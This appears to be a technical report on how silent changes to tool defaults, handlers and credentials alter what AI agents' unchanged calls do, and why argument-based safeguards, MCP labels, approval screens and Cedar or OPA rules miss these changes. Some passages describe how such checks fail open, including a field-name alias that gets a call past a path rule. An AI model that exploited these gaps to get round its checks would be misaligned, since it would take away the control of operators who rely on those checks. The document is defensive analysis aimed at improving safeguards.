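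Whatever default the service gives `priority`, adding the field can change the effect of every call from this agent, because those calls already contain a value for it. A test of whether a new field is harmless therefore has to include calls that already contain the field's name, since those calls were valid if the old server accepted them.

Language models make such collisions more likely because they sometimes supply field names learned from similar tools. An agent may send a stray field in only some calls, whereas an ordinary program would send it every time, so a developer who inspects a few of the agent's calls could miss it.

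This is possible but hasn't been documented. It could have happened with the Azure option if a caller wrote `public-network-access: false` before beta.32 and the older server accepted and ignored it. After the upgrade, the caller's new caches would have been closed to public network access, and any application that had come to depend on that access would have failed. Kim and Kang's 30 pairs don't test this, because their calls omitted the field. Before releasing a new field, a provider that keeps records of incoming requests can search them for the proposed name and choose another if callers are already using it.

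## The same fields read in a new way

Setting a value explicitly protects a caller only as long as the service interprets that value the same way. If the handler *h* or the context *c* changes, rather than the defaults, the call contains nothing for the caller to correct.

### Conversions that moved to another day

On 10 June 2025, Meta began to ignore two parameters in its advertising reports, so callers who had explicitly chosen how to date conversions, such as purchases or completed forms, lost that choice. If someone sees an ad on Monday and buys on Friday, the purchase can count towards Monday (impression time) or Friday (conversion time). Callers used to pick one of these, or a mixture, according to *Facebook Ads (Meta) API updates*, a guide from the data company Windsor.ai.

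The time used for a conversion now depends on the conversion's type. Supermetrics' *Facebook Ads reach and attribution changes*, a notice to customers of another reporting tool, explains that conversions on Meta's own services, such as forms on Facebook, use impression time, while those elsewhere, such as forms on the advertiser's website, use conversion time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advertiser runs two campaigns to collect enquiries, one with a Facebook form and one with a form on its website. Each spends $300 between Monday and Wednesday and then stops. Each brings in 12 enquiries, three by Wednesday and nine later in the week. The following Monday, an agent requests the figures for Monday to Wednesday:

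| How the report dates enquiries | Facebook form | Website form |
|---|---|---|
| Impression time for both | 12 enquiries, $25 each | 12 enquiries, $25 each |
| Conversion time for both | 3 enquiries, $100 each | 3 enquiries, $100 each |
| Meta's rule since June 2025 | 12 enquiries, $25 each | 3 enquiries, $100 each |

The campaigns performed equally well, and either of the old settings would have shown a tie. Under the new rule the website form looks four times as expensive, so an agent told to favour the cheaper campaign follows its instructions and moves the website's budget to Facebook.

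The distortion would be small for campaigns that spend steadily for months, because late enquiries from one week make up for those still to come from the next. It is largest when spending has just started, stopped or jumped, which is also when a budget-setting agent has decisions to make.

Meta could have returned an error to callers who still sent the old parameters, but that would have stopped every saved report that contained them. Supermetrics told its customers that existing queries would keep running with the setting ignored. By contrast, after Meta retired `CREDIT` as a category for regulated ads in January 2025, it blocked new ads that used the value and returned an error.

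A later change to the same reports affected attribution windows, which Meta's *Insights API* defines as the periods in which a conversion still counts towards an ad. Meta announced that from 12 January 2026 it would return no data for two of these windows, which covered people who had seen an ad up to 7 or 28 days earlier. If an agent's code turns missing data into zero, an ad that sells well can appear to have sold nothing.

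### Security fixes behind an unchanged schema

Kim and Kang tested two tool servers whose developers had fixed a security flaw without changing the relevant schema. The first, Reference Git, lets agents work with Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. In release 2025.11.25, the handler passed Git text that Git treated as a command option, and the call created a file on the computer. Release 2025.12.18 rejects the same call. Kim and Kang ran both releases three times and got the same results each time.

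The second server, DBHub, connects agents to databases and has a read-only mode. In that mode, version 0.22.2 accepted a call that changed the database, but version 0.22.6 rejected it in all five runs with an error naming the read-only rule. To enforce the mode, DBHub must sort commands into those that only read and those that may write. The meaning of "read-only" therefore depends on how each release classifies commands, and it can change while the operator's setting stays the same.

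Both upgrades are easy to notice because a call that used to succeed now fails with a reason. Returning to the older release gives no such signal. An operator might let an agent explore a company's live database unsupervised because read-only mode is on. If someone then reinstalls the old version, some writes succeed again, even though the setting is still on and the schema is unchanged. Kim and Kang conclude that neither comparing schemas nor fetching the tool list again can reveal such a change.

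Kim and Kang analysed the source code of eight releases of each server. Four Reference Git releases allowed the dangerous call and four rejected it. For DBHub, four allowed it, one rejected it, and the analysis of the other three was inconclusive because the developers had reorganised the code so much. Kim and Kang chose releases around known fixes, so these counts don't indicate how common such changes are. Also, few honest callers would send these arguments.

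### An empty request in someone else's session

When a call has no arguments, its meaning depends entirely on the defaults and the context. In Kim and Kang's case with OpenClaw, software that includes a tool for listing tasks, a small language model was first connected to an empty session. The model called the tool with no arguments, which amounts to asking for the tasks in the current session. A reconnection that did not account for the waiting call then selected a different session, where the researchers had placed one task.

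The call returned that task in all three runs. When Kim and Kang sent it to the original session, it returned an empty list all three times. The experiment involved two OpenClaw releases with identical schemas for the tool, but Kim and Kang attribute the difference in results to the session. They arranged the reconnection themselves, so the runs show that the mix-up is possible but not how often it happens.

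Listing the wrong tasks could expose one user's work to another. A tool that cancelled every task in the current session would do more damage with the same empty request. The service's developers could prevent both problems by requiring a session identifier in the tool call. This would move the choice of session from the context *c* into the arguments *a*, so a call that reached the wrong session would no longer match that session.

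A session is one of many inputs that a call doesn't contain. In an appendix, Kim and Kang list what an operator would have to record to pin down a tool's meaning. The list includes the program itself, its configuration, the versions of its secrets, the revisions of the services it relies on and its feature flags, which turn parts of the program on or off without a new release. If someone flips a flag at noon, calls at 11:59 and 12:01 can have different effects even though the release number is the same.

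The price of an agent's work can also rise while its calls stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the company bills tool definitions as input tokens, the small units of text it charges for. If the developer of a server with 15 tools adds 200 tokens of explanation to each, every request to the model grows by 3,000 tokens. An agent that makes 50 such requests during a task is then billed for 150,000 extra tokens, before any discount for repeated text. The longer descriptions may well be worth the cost, since they can help a model choose the right arguments, but the agent's owner is paying for a decision the server's developer made.

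### Absent, null, empty and zero

Updates to existing records are especially easy to misread, because a caller has several ways of providing nothing. It can leave a field out, write `null` (JSON's marker for "no value"), write an empty list or write the number zero. Suppose an agent changes the title of a meeting that has two guests, Ana and Ben, and a reminder 30 minutes before the start. Depending on the handler, the rest of its call can have either of these effects:

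| The call also contains | One possible handler | Another possible handler |
|---|---|---|
| No `guests` field | Keeps both guests | Treats the call as a complete new record and removes both |
| `"guests": null` | Treats `null` as an omission and keeps both | Deletes the field and both guests with it |
| `"guests": []` | Ignores the empty list and keeps both | Empties the guest list |
| `"reminder_minutes": 0` | Drops the zero and keeps the 30-minute reminder | Moves the reminder to the start of the meeting |

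Each handler in the table is reasonable, and all of them can accept the same schema. A developer who replaces one with another changes what existing calls do.

*JSON Merge Patch* (Hoffman and Snell, 2014), an IETF proposed standard, gives one consistent answer. An update leaves omitted fields unchanged and removes fields set to `null`. A list in the update replaces the old list entirely, so an update containing only a new guest, Cy, removes Ana and Ben. Hoffman and Snell note that the format suits only records that don't need to store `null` as a value, because `null` means removal.

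Some model providers give `null` nearly the opposite meaning. OpenAI recommends a strict mode, which ensures that the model's arguments fit the schema, but the developer must mark every field as required. To keep a field optional in practice, the developer allows `null` as a value, and the model writes `null` when it has nothing to put there.

An agent in strict mode that wants only to rename a meeting may therefore write:

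```
{ "title": "Budget review", "room": null, "guests": null }
```

A handler that discards nulls will change only the title, while one that follows JSON Merge Patch will also remove the room and all the guests. A server's developer might switch from the first to the second for a good reason, such as giving callers a way to cancel a room. The schema would not have to change if it already allowed `null`.

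The agent's developer can also cause this problem without changing the tool. OpenAI has two main interfaces for calling its models. When the `strict` setting is omitted, Chat Completions leaves strict mode off, while Responses tries to convert the tool's schema to strict mode and falls back to non-strict mode only if it can't. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model can call tools only through Responses. If a developer moves an agent to that model and keeps the same tool definitions, the agent may start writing `null` in fields it used to leave out. An agent framework can also turn on strict mode. When codefromthecrypt (2025) asked how to declare an optional parameter in OpenAI's framework, a maintainer replied that its standard way of defining a tool enforces strict mode, so parameters are required.

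When a service rejects `null`, the error at least makes the mismatch visible. In *Storefront MCP search_shop_catalog no longer accepting null filters*, a user of the shopping platform Shopify reported that a search tool had stopped accepting `null` for some optional arguments. The error message listed the four invalid fields and the type each required, which is enough for a model to correct the call.

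GitHub silently changed how its MCP server handles empty lists. The server's `issue_write` tool edits issues, the entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks. RossTarrant (2026), in *fix*, explains that the tool used to treat an empty list of labels or assignees as an omitted field, so an agent could not remove every label or unassign everyone. Since GitHub merged the correction into the server's code on 4 June 2026, an empty list clears the existing entries. The developers edited only the handler's file and its tests.

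The new reading makes more sense, and callers who wanted to clear a list needed it. But an agent might have been sending empty lists of labels and assignees with every edit because its model tends to fill in every field. After the upgrade, when that agent corrects a spelling mistake in an issue's title, it also removes the issue's labels and assignees.

A GitLab client library received a similar correction, but its documentation had been right all along. According to GitLab's *fix(workitems): Clear AssigneeIDs and CRMContactIDs when passed an empty slice to UpdateWorkItem*, the comments in the library's code already stated that an empty list would clear the assignees, but the library dropped the list before sending the request. The fix gave developers who relied on the comments the result they had asked for. For those who had tested the library and found empty lists harmless, the same call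 now cleared the assignees.

The Protocol Buffers *Application Note* describes two ways that Google's data format can handle a field. With explicit presence, the software records whether the caller set the field. With implicit presence, it keeps only the value and doesn't send zeros or empty text, so the receiver can't tell whether the caller chose zero, cleared the field or never set it.

Under implicit presence, an agent that sets `reminder_minutes` to 0 sends an update that omits the field, and the meeting keeps its 30-minute warning. To set the value to zero, the update must also include a field mask, which is a list of the fields to change. A developer can solve the problem by marking the field `optional`, which gives a numeric field explicit presence. The change is wire-compatible but, according to the note, may be unsafe for a particular application. Once the tool server uses the new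 definition, zeros that an agent had been writing as filler will start to change people's reminders.

A program in the middle can also undo the correction. The note describes two programs that pass a message back and forth, one with explicit presence and one without. The number 1 survives the round trip, but 0 comes back as an unset field. A developer who tests the reminder with 10 minutes would therefore see it work and could miss that it fails for 0. Lists are harder still, because Protocol Buffers never distinguishes an empty list from a missing one. GitHub's solution of checking whether the caller had supplied the list would not work there without a field mask or something similar.

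### Keys that gained new powers

The context *c* also includes the credentials behind a call, which can gain powers after someone has decided how carefully to guard them. For years, Google told developers that the API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret. A website that displays a map includes its key in the page's source, where any visitor can read it, and Google used the key mainly to identify which project to bill.

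In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Truffle Security, February 2026), Leon describes what happened when Google used the same kind of key for Gemini, its family of AI models. If anyone on a project turned on the Gemini API, the project's existing unrestricted keys could start to work for Gemini too, without notice to the person who had created them. A stranger who copied the key from the map page could then read files the project had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on its account.

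Leon's team searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. The report gives no figure for how many of those keys thieves had used. One key belonged to Google and had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The team used that key to obtain Gemini's list of models.

Google first replied that the behaviour was intended. It had reasonable grounds, since the project's own staff had turned Gemini on and Google lets developers restrict a key to particular services. Leon answers that the key was harmless when the developer published it on Google's advice, and became a credential only when a colleague later turned Gemini on. Leon's argument is stronger, because restricting the key would have seemed unnecessary when the developer published it, and nobody prompted the developer to reconsider.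 Google later largely agreed. It reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December 2025 and began to block exposed keys from Gemini, though it was still working on the underlying cause two months later.

The developer's map request works exactly as before, so this change differs from the others in who can exploit it. But it alters the effect of any call that publishes the key. An agent that uploads a website to a public repository may include a Maps key in the page, as Google's instructions recommended and many older examples do. Before the project turned on Gemini, that upload published an identifier used for billing. The same upload, with identical files and arguments, can now give strangers access to the project's data.

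## How often this happens and whether callers are told

The cases so far show that silent changes happen, including at large providers, but not how common they are. Researchers have counted many thousands of changes to software packages and services, but none of these studies counts harmful actions by agents. The figures therefore show only how often the conditions for harm arise.

### Counts from software libraries

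*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes, which are changes to a library that make programs using it fail or behave unexpectedly. Of the 21 studies that dealt with the nature of the change, 18 examined syntactic changes, such as a removed or renamed function. Only 9 examined behavioural changes, which leave old calls valid but change what they do. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to behavioural changes being harder to measure. A program can list syntactic changes by comparing two versions of the code, but finding behavioural ones takes manual inspection or tests.

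The largest count of behavioural changes in the review comes from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. In *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 381 popular projects and searched their histories for changes that the developers had called breaking. They found 5,242, then discarded those that had very long notes, announced several breaking changes at once, didn't touch the main code or gave no reason. Of the 1,519 changes left, which came from 131 projects, 68.1 percent were behavioural.

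In 203 cases, or 13 percent of the total, the developers changed what happens when a caller doesn't provide a value. For example, npm's command-line program began to treat a missing depth setting as zero. Another 231 changes altered how the code processes an option the caller does provide. Some of these removed support for a value and could cause an error, so not all of them were silent.

The 13 percent is a share of the breaking changes that developers noticed, labelled and explained. To find out how many breaking changes developers had not documented, Kong and colleagues ran projects' own tests before and after a sample of ordinary code changes. The tests exposed 173 breaking changes, of which the developers had documented 165. This is reassuring only for changes that tests can catch. When the researchers ran the same kind of test on 2,724 changes already labelled as breaking, the tests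 missed 19 percent, often because the new behaviour appeared only under external conditions such as a network error. Neither count includes changes that both the developers and the tests missed.

Side effects may be especially easy to miss, because a test usually checks what a function returns. In a study of Java libraries, Chen and colleagues found 296 behavioural incompatibilities, of which 162 changed a returned value, 105 changed how errors arise, and only 29 changed stored state or a side effect. The incompatibilities that only an elaborate test would reveal made up 36 percent of the sample but caused 54 percent of the related bugs in real programs.

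According to Chen and colleagues, Montandon and colleagues found 93 changed defaults in three Python libraries for data analysis: 77 in Scikit-Learn, 11 in Pandas and 5 in NumPy. One was the default for `gamma`, a setting in `SVC`, a Scikit-Learn tool that learns to sort data into categories. `gamma` controls how far the influence of each training example reaches. The old default was calculated from the number of columns in the data, while the new one also depends on how widely the values vary. In one example, this change raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 with no change to the code that called it.

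*Who Broke Me?* (2026), a paper on repairing programs after an upgrade, cites the same study's finding that changed defaults affected 35 percent of the programs it analysed that use Scikit-Learn. That figure may not apply to the services agents use. Scikit-Learn's functions have long lists of optional settings, so callers leave many of them out. A changed default in Scikit-Learn also usually alters a calculation rather than causing an email to be sent or a record to be deleted.

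### What a comparison of specifications misses

In *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, Serbout and Pautasso (2024) studied 3,075 web APIs whose developers keep an OpenAPI description on GitHub. They used a program to compare each version's description with the previous one and found 506,273 changes. Under semantic versioning, the first part of the version number should go up whenever a change may break existing callers. Even on the most generous reading, 1,970 of the APIs had released breaking changes without increasing that number.

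The method can't detect a change to an API's code if the description stays the same, because the program then compares two identical files. Serbout and Pautasso also kept only APIs with a new version that visibly altered the API, so a service that had changed only its code would not have entered the sample. They acknowledge that the method may miss subtle changes and that the true impact may be larger.

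New fields do show up in the descriptions, and they are common. The program found 12,794 new optional parameters across 1,343 APIs and 19,814 new optional request-body properties across 1,019 APIs. Serbout and Pautasso rated both types of change as non-breaking. Most of these fields probably have neutral defaults, but confirming that would require sending the same request to both versions of each service and comparing the effects.

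### Counts for MCP servers

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (November 2026) provide the closest thing to a count for agents' tools in *SchemaCaps*. They installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and requested each release's list of tools. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between successive releases. The changes were concentrated in servers from outside developers, which averaged almost five changed tools per update. The official reference servers averaged about one changed tool for every four updates.

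In 580 of the 1,197 cases, every old call stayed valid, and 412 of those changes widened what a call could contain. For instance, Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents operate a computer, added a `shell` field to a command-running tool, which let the agent choose which program would interpret its commands.

A wider schema lets an agent write something new, but a call written as before may still do what it did, so the 412 is not a count of silent changes in what a call does. Two of the narrower counts are more relevant. In 167 of the 580 changes, a schema that had rejected undeclared fields gained a new field, which could have an active default. Only one of the 580 altered a default declared in the schema.

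Finding only that one case is weak evidence that defaults rarely change. Ameur and colleagues read the `default` keyword, so they could not see defaults set only in the server's code. Their sample also does not represent MCP servers as a whole. It consists of official servers and heavily downloaded npm packages that run on the user's own machine, and it leaves out servers that agents reach over the web, such as the copy that GitHub hosts. They present the work as proof that such changes exist and do not estimate the overall rate.

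A larger study, *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1 percent. These figures do not show what the changes do, and a modification can be as small as a reworded description. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a public dataset of servers and the projects that use them, may eventually support a broader count, but it leaves tracking tools across versions to future releases.

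Even a complete count of changed defaults would not give the number of harmful actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents call a tool 10,000 times a week, that 60 percent of the calls omit the changed field, and that the new default is wrong for 5 percent of those. That one change would cause 300 unwanted effects a week, while a hundred changes to tools that nobody uses would cause none. Estimating harm would require records of what agents send and what their users wanted, which none of these studies collected.

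### What providers count as breaking

Whether callers get a warning depends partly on whether the provider regards the change as breaking, because most providers promise advance notice or a new version only for changes of that sort. Their rules differ:

| Provider | New default for an existing field | New optional field |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Breaking, and forbidden within a major version | Allowed if omitting it preserves the old behaviour |
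| MongoDB | Breaking within a version | Allowed if it introduces no incompatibility |
| Stripe | Labelled breaking in a September 2026 case | Compatible |
| GitHub's web API | On neither its breaking nor its additive list | Additive, so not breaking |
| Microsoft Graph | On neither list | Compatible if the field has a default or can be null |
| Meta (practice in 2025) | Tied to a new version in one case, apparently not in another | Added to versions already in use |

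Google's *Backwards compatibility*, part of the company's guidelines for API designers, is the only one of these to address both changes in detail. It requires that adding a field not change how the service treats callers who don't know about it. Its example is a `page_size` field added to a request that used to return every item. If the default page size is smaller than the full list, an old client will treat the first page as the whole list. An agent that deletes every account missing from the list could then delete accounts that were on the second page. The guide also bans changing defaults, but the ban covers only fixed values, not those the service works out for each request.

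MongoDB, a database company, has a similar ban. Stripe listed new optional parameters as backwards-compatible in 2022, and its changelog still labels typical additions "Non-breaking". The changelog labels an entry of 30 September 2026, "Updates Financial Connections Session defaults", as "Breaking", but this doesn't commit Stripe to treating every changed default that way.

GitHub's *API Versions* lists removed parameters, new required parameters and new validation rules as breaking changes, all of which tend to make old calls fail. A changed default, which lets old calls succeed, appears on neither this list nor the list of non-breaking changes, so developers can't tell from the policy whether they would be warned about one. The lists are only examples, and GitHub could still decide that a particular default matters enough to need a new version. The policy also covers only GitHub's web API,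 but the default for new repositories changed in its MCP server, which has its own release numbers. Under semantic versioning, that server's step from 1.3.0 to 1.4.0 would mean that users' old calls were safe.

Microsoft has a comparable pair of lists for Graph, its API for Office and account data. It counts any new property with a default as compatible and doesn't require the default to preserve the old behaviour. Until April 2024, anyone with an organisational or personal Microsoft account could sign in to a newly registered application if the caller didn't specify an audience. Microsoft then changed the default to members of the developer's own organisation. It announced the change on a page of new features, and Graph is still at version 1.0. The team behind Azure's command-line program is stricter and treats changed defaults as a separate category of breaking change, with a 30-day announcement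 period.

Providers can set these promises aside for security reasons. Google allows breaking changes to any part of an API in an emergency, such as a security concern, and doesn't promise any warning. GitHub also reserves the right to act without notice. These exceptions are sensible, since announcing a flaw weeks before fixing it would help attackers. But providers often change defaults to reduce exposure, so some of the changes discussed here could fall under these exceptions.

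### Who receives the notice

Providers write their notices for developers. Stripe's *Upgrade your integration* tells them to specify an API version in their code and to read the changelog before moving to a newer one. The changelog for the release of 30 September 2026 has more than 50 entries, so a developer has to work out which ones affect the calls an agent might make. Stripe's *Versioning* says the company makes breaking changes only in two major releases a year, which reduces this work.

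A caller that doesn't specify an API version can miss even a well-announced change, because the version itself has a default that can change. Stripe defaults to the account's version, which a colleague can change in the account settings. GitHub currently defaults to the version of 28 November 2022, which it will support until 10 March 2028. After that date, requests that specify the old version will fail with an error, while requests that specify none will move to the next oldest version and may behave differently.

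GitHub also puts some warnings in the API's replies. As a version nears retirement, each reply includes that version's removal date. These warnings go to software rather than people, usually to the tool server, and the model sees them only if the server's developer passes them on. They don't explain which calls will behave differently after that date.

When an API changes, the agent receives at most a new schema. A model starting a new task gets the current list of tools with nothing to mark what has changed, and it normally has no old list to compare it with. Liu and colleagues had a language model alter 123 servers in ways that imitated real updates, then gave agents the same tasks before and after the changes. Task scores fell by 13.7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 14.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that seeing the current schema isn't enough for an agent to adapt to it. Newer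 models may cope better, and the scores measure completed tasks rather than harmful effects.

A user who approved a tool may not be told when it changes. Ameur and colleagues built a server that widened a file-reading tool mid-session by lifting a restriction on which files it could read and adding a field for a web address. The server then sent a notice that its tool list had changed. MCP's official software kits for TypeScript and Python passed the notice on only if the application's developer had written code to receive it, and both sent a call that only the new schema allowed. The researchers found in the source code of VS Code, Microsoft's programming editor, that approvals are tied to a tool's name, so they remain valid when its schema changes. They surveyed eight products in September 2026 and found none that asks the user to approve a widened tool again, though they could not determine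 what two of them do.

All of these channels cover only changes that are visible in the schema or that someone chose to announce, so they can miss a change like the one Kim and Kang found in DBHub's read-only mode.

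## Why safeguards that read the arguments miss the change

A check that runs just before a call can prevent harm even if nobody has told the agent or its user about a change. Most of these checks are argument-based safeguards, which evaluate a call by its tool name and the arguments written in it. A silent change alters neither, but it can change the call's effect, which also depends on the defaults, the context and the handler. A safeguard can therefore pass a call that moves a meeting on Monday, then pass the same call on Tuesday, when it also emails forty people.

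### Rules, amount limits and lists of tools

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a typical rule-based safeguard, a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the customer's rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway is separate from the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without involving the agent's developers. Customers can write the rules in ordinary English, and AWS converts them into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules.

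According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these rules can refer only to the caller's identity, the gateway, the tool and `context.input`, which holds the tool's input parameters. AWS generates the list of available fields from the MCP tool definitions and converts each field's type, such as text or whole number. AWS does not mention converting defaults. Even if the gateway copied defaults, it would copy the published ones, which may differ from those the handler applies.

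A limit on an amount is a rule of this kind. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows a refund only if `context.input.amount` is below 500. That limit is $500 only while the handler treats the amount as dollars. If the refund service started defaulting to each customer's own currency, a British customer could receive £499, which is worth well over $500. The rule would still allow the call because 499 is below 500.

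Some calls that move money contain no amount. An agent can create a Stripe invoice with only the customer's identifier, and the pending charges then determine the total. A limit on an amount field has nothing to check here, whichever default Stripe applies.

Other safeguards check only the tool's name. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, describes a policy that permits only a `search` tool, so the framework blocks a call to `delete_record`. This is strong protection against the blocked tools, because no change of default can make them run. But whoever writes the list decides which tools are dangerous based on what they do at the time. A tool that moves meetings probably won't be blocked, and it will stay unblocked when the service starts to email guests.

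The call that a rule checks can also differ from the call that runs. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, examined the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it silently drops fields it doesn't recognise and accepts alternative names for some that it does, such as `path` for `file_path`. If a company protects a folder with a rule on `file_path`, and the rule checks the call before Claude Code corrects the name, a call that uses `path` gets past the rule.

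### MCP's read-only and destructive labels

An MCP server can attach labels to its tools that describe their general behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026) reviews the four yes-or-no labels, all of which have cautious defaults:

| Label | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes can destroy something, not only add to it | Yes |
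| `idempotentHint` | The client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

Clients mostly use the labels to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. A client might run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before running a destructive one.

Each label applies to the whole tool, so it can't distinguish a calendar update that notifies guests from one that doesn't. It also stays the same when the handler changes, unless the developer remembers to edit it. Sometimes no label would need editing, because none of the four specifically covers sending emails or charging money. A developer could honestly mark the meeting tool as non-destructive both before and after it begins to notify guests.

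A change to a tool can also make its label false, which is easy to overlook. Moving a meeting with forty guests to 3 pm twice has the same effect as moving it once, so the tool is correctly labeled `idempotentHint: true`, and a client can retry after a network failure. If the tool later starts emailing guests on every update, the label is no longer true, and each retry may send forty more emails.

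The protocol's main protection is that clients must treat labels as unreliable unless they come from a trusted server. This guards against developers who lie, but not against an outdated label on an honest company's server. The cautious defaults help only if clients respect them, and Model Context Protocol reports that many servers have no labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. A working group is considering whether clients should obtain some labels while the program runs. A label worked out for each call could at least distinguish two uses of the same tool.

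### What an approval screen shows

Many agent products ask a person to approve risky calls. For the invented `move_event` call, a typical approval screen would show the tool's name, the event and the new time. The person has to infer the rest from experience, including whether the call sends emails. If the last 50 approved calls sent none, the person can reasonably expect that the next one won't either, but the screen looks the same after the default changes. This is a problem even if the call runs immediately after approval, with no time for an update in between.

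Such a screen would not show GitHub's change. Kim and Kang's call to create a repository contains only the name `project-x`, so an approver would read the same line whether the server was about to create a public repository or a private one.

A later review of the logs has the same gap. Pan points out in *The Tool Default Argument Is a Policy Decision in Disguise* that most records of an agent's work show the arguments the model chose to pass but omit the page size, time limit or scope that the defaults supplied. If an agent misses an urgent support ticket because a search returned only the first 20 results, the log shows a sensible search but not the limit.

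Adding the schema's defaults to the approval screen would help with a change like GitHub's, where the developers updated the schema and the handler together. But if a developer updated only the handler, the screen would show "Notify guests: no (default)" above a button that sends the emails, which is worse than leaving the field blank.

### How rule engines treat a missing value

A rule that tests `notify` must still return a result when a call omits that field. A safeguard fails open if it lets such a call through and fails closed if it blocks the call. Many engines can do either, depending on how the author words the rule.

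According to Cedar's security guide, Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule applies, a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. Reading a missing field produces an error. If a `forbid` rule reads `notify` and the field is missing, Cedar skips the rule, and a general `permit` lets the call through. If the policy instead relies on a `permit` rule that requires `notify` to be false, Cedar skips that rule and denies the call because nothing permits it.

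One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud software, describes a Cedar rule that fails open. The `forbid` rule blocks connections to an administrators' endpoint unless a field called `viaAdminNetwork` is true. The rule's author expected the field to be `false` for connections from elsewhere, but the application omits it. The rule then fails with an error, so Cedar ignores the rule and the connection succeeds. The only trace is an error in the diagnostic output.

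Cedar's validator can catch this mistake early, because it flags any rule that reads an optional field without first checking that the field exists. AWS requires rules for its gateway to pass validation. The obvious correction is to forbid a call if it satisfies this condition:

```
context.input has notify && context.input.notify == true
```

The error disappears, but calls without the field still pass. The rule now treats a missing `notify` as meaning no notification, which was true of the calendar service when the author wrote the rule. A sample rule in AWS's *Common policy patterns* does the opposite for another field, permitting an order only if the call contains a shipping address.

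In Open Policy Agent (OPA), another engine for access rules, a rule written to block calls with a missing field can let them through. A comparison with a missing value is undefined rather than true or false, and a rule with an undefined condition has no effect. An author who wants to stop every call that doesn't explicitly turn notifications off might write a rule that denies the call if `notify != false`. OPA's *Policy Language* specifies that `!=` is also undefined for missing values, so the rule never stops a call without the field.

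| Rule | Result if the call has no `notify` |
|---|---|
| Cedar: `forbid` if `notify` is true, alongside a general `permit` | The call passes |
| Cedar: `permit` only if `notify` is false | The engine stops the call |
| OPA: deny if `notify == true` | The call passes |
| OPA: deny if `notify != false` | The call passes |
| OPA: allow only if `notify == false` | The engine stops the call |

A missing value can disable an Open Policy Agent (OPA) rule even when the value is irrelevant to the decision. In one example from the OPA documentation, a rule should reject a user whose location isn't on an approved list, but it produces no result because its error message includes a username and the request doesn't contain one. The project recommends a newer way of writing messages that avoids this.

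OPA also has a `default` keyword, which lets a policy author supply a value when one is missing. If the author does this for `notify`, the calendar call has three defaults for it, in the schema, the handler and the rule. Only the handler's default determines whether guests get an email, and changing it doesn't update the other two.

HashiCorp, which makes server management software, chose to fail closed. According to HashiCorp's *Language*, a policy counts as false if its main rule returns an undefined result, and the application can detect that a missing value was the cause.

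Checkers written by language models can also mishandle missing values. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for such checkers, includes a task with a DNA-analysis tool whose optional field `mutation_type` defaults to "insertion". The prompt stated this default, but the model's checker treated a missing field as empty text and rejected a correct call. Its own tests hadn't revealed the error because none omitted the field.

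### A thousand calendar updates

An invented example shows how many actions a rule that fails open can miss after a default changes. An agent makes 1,000 calendar updates, of which 950 omit `notify` and 50 set it to true. A rule asks a person for approval whenever `notify` is true.

| | Default is false | Default is true |
|---|---|---|
| Updates that notify guests | 50 | 1,000 |
| Notifying updates that the rule catches | 50 | 50 |
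| Catch rate | 100% | 5% |

The agent and the rule are the same in both columns. The person who approves calls gets 50 requests either way, so they can't tell from their workload that 950 updates now notify people without approval. A manager who judged the safeguard by the number of calls it stopped would think it was working normally.

In general, if *t* calls set the field to true and *m* omit it, the catch rate after the default flips is

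**catch rate = *t* / (*t* + *m*)**

The rate falls sharply even if the agent usually sets the field. Suppose 750 updates set `notify` to false, 200 omit it and 50 set it to true. After the change, 250 updates notify guests and the rule still catches 50 of them, or 20 percent. The agent rarely asks for notifications, so even a small share of omissions outnumbers the calls the rule was written to catch.

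### The price of a stricter rule

A stricter rule lets an update through without approval only if `notify` is explicitly false. It catches every notification under either default, but in the original example it sends all 1,000 updates for approval, because none contains an explicit false. While the default is false, 950 of those approvals are unnecessary. At 20 seconds each, the approvals take about 17 minutes under the looser rule and more than five and a half hours under the stricter one.

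Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm. Let *c* be the cost of one approval, *H* the harm from one notification that nobody approved, and *p* the chance that the default is true when the call runs. For each call that omits the field, the stricter rule is worth its cost if

***pH* > *c***

If an approval prompt takes 20 seconds of an employee's time, worth 20 cents, and the chance of a flipped default is 1 percent, the prompt is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent exceeds $20. A stray email about a moved meeting may not do that much harm, but publishing a company's source code easily does. This holds only if the employee reads every request. Someone who has just approved several hundred harmless updates may well approve the next without looking, and then the extra prompts take up time without adding protection.

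The stricter rule requires fewer approvals if the agent writes the value itself. If the 950 updates contained `notify: false`, the rule would require 50 approvals and catch every notification under either default. This works only if the handler reads the field, which some servers don't do. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent a field that the schema didn't contain to five commercial search and data services, and four ignored it and returned normal results. Kim and Kang found a related limit when they prompted a model to write safe values explicitly. The model did so, but nine of the 16 completed calls ran on a different release from the one whose schema it had read.

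The stricter rule also covers only the fields its author knew about. After the calendar service adds `rebook_room`, an update with `notify: false` still passes the rule but books a second room.

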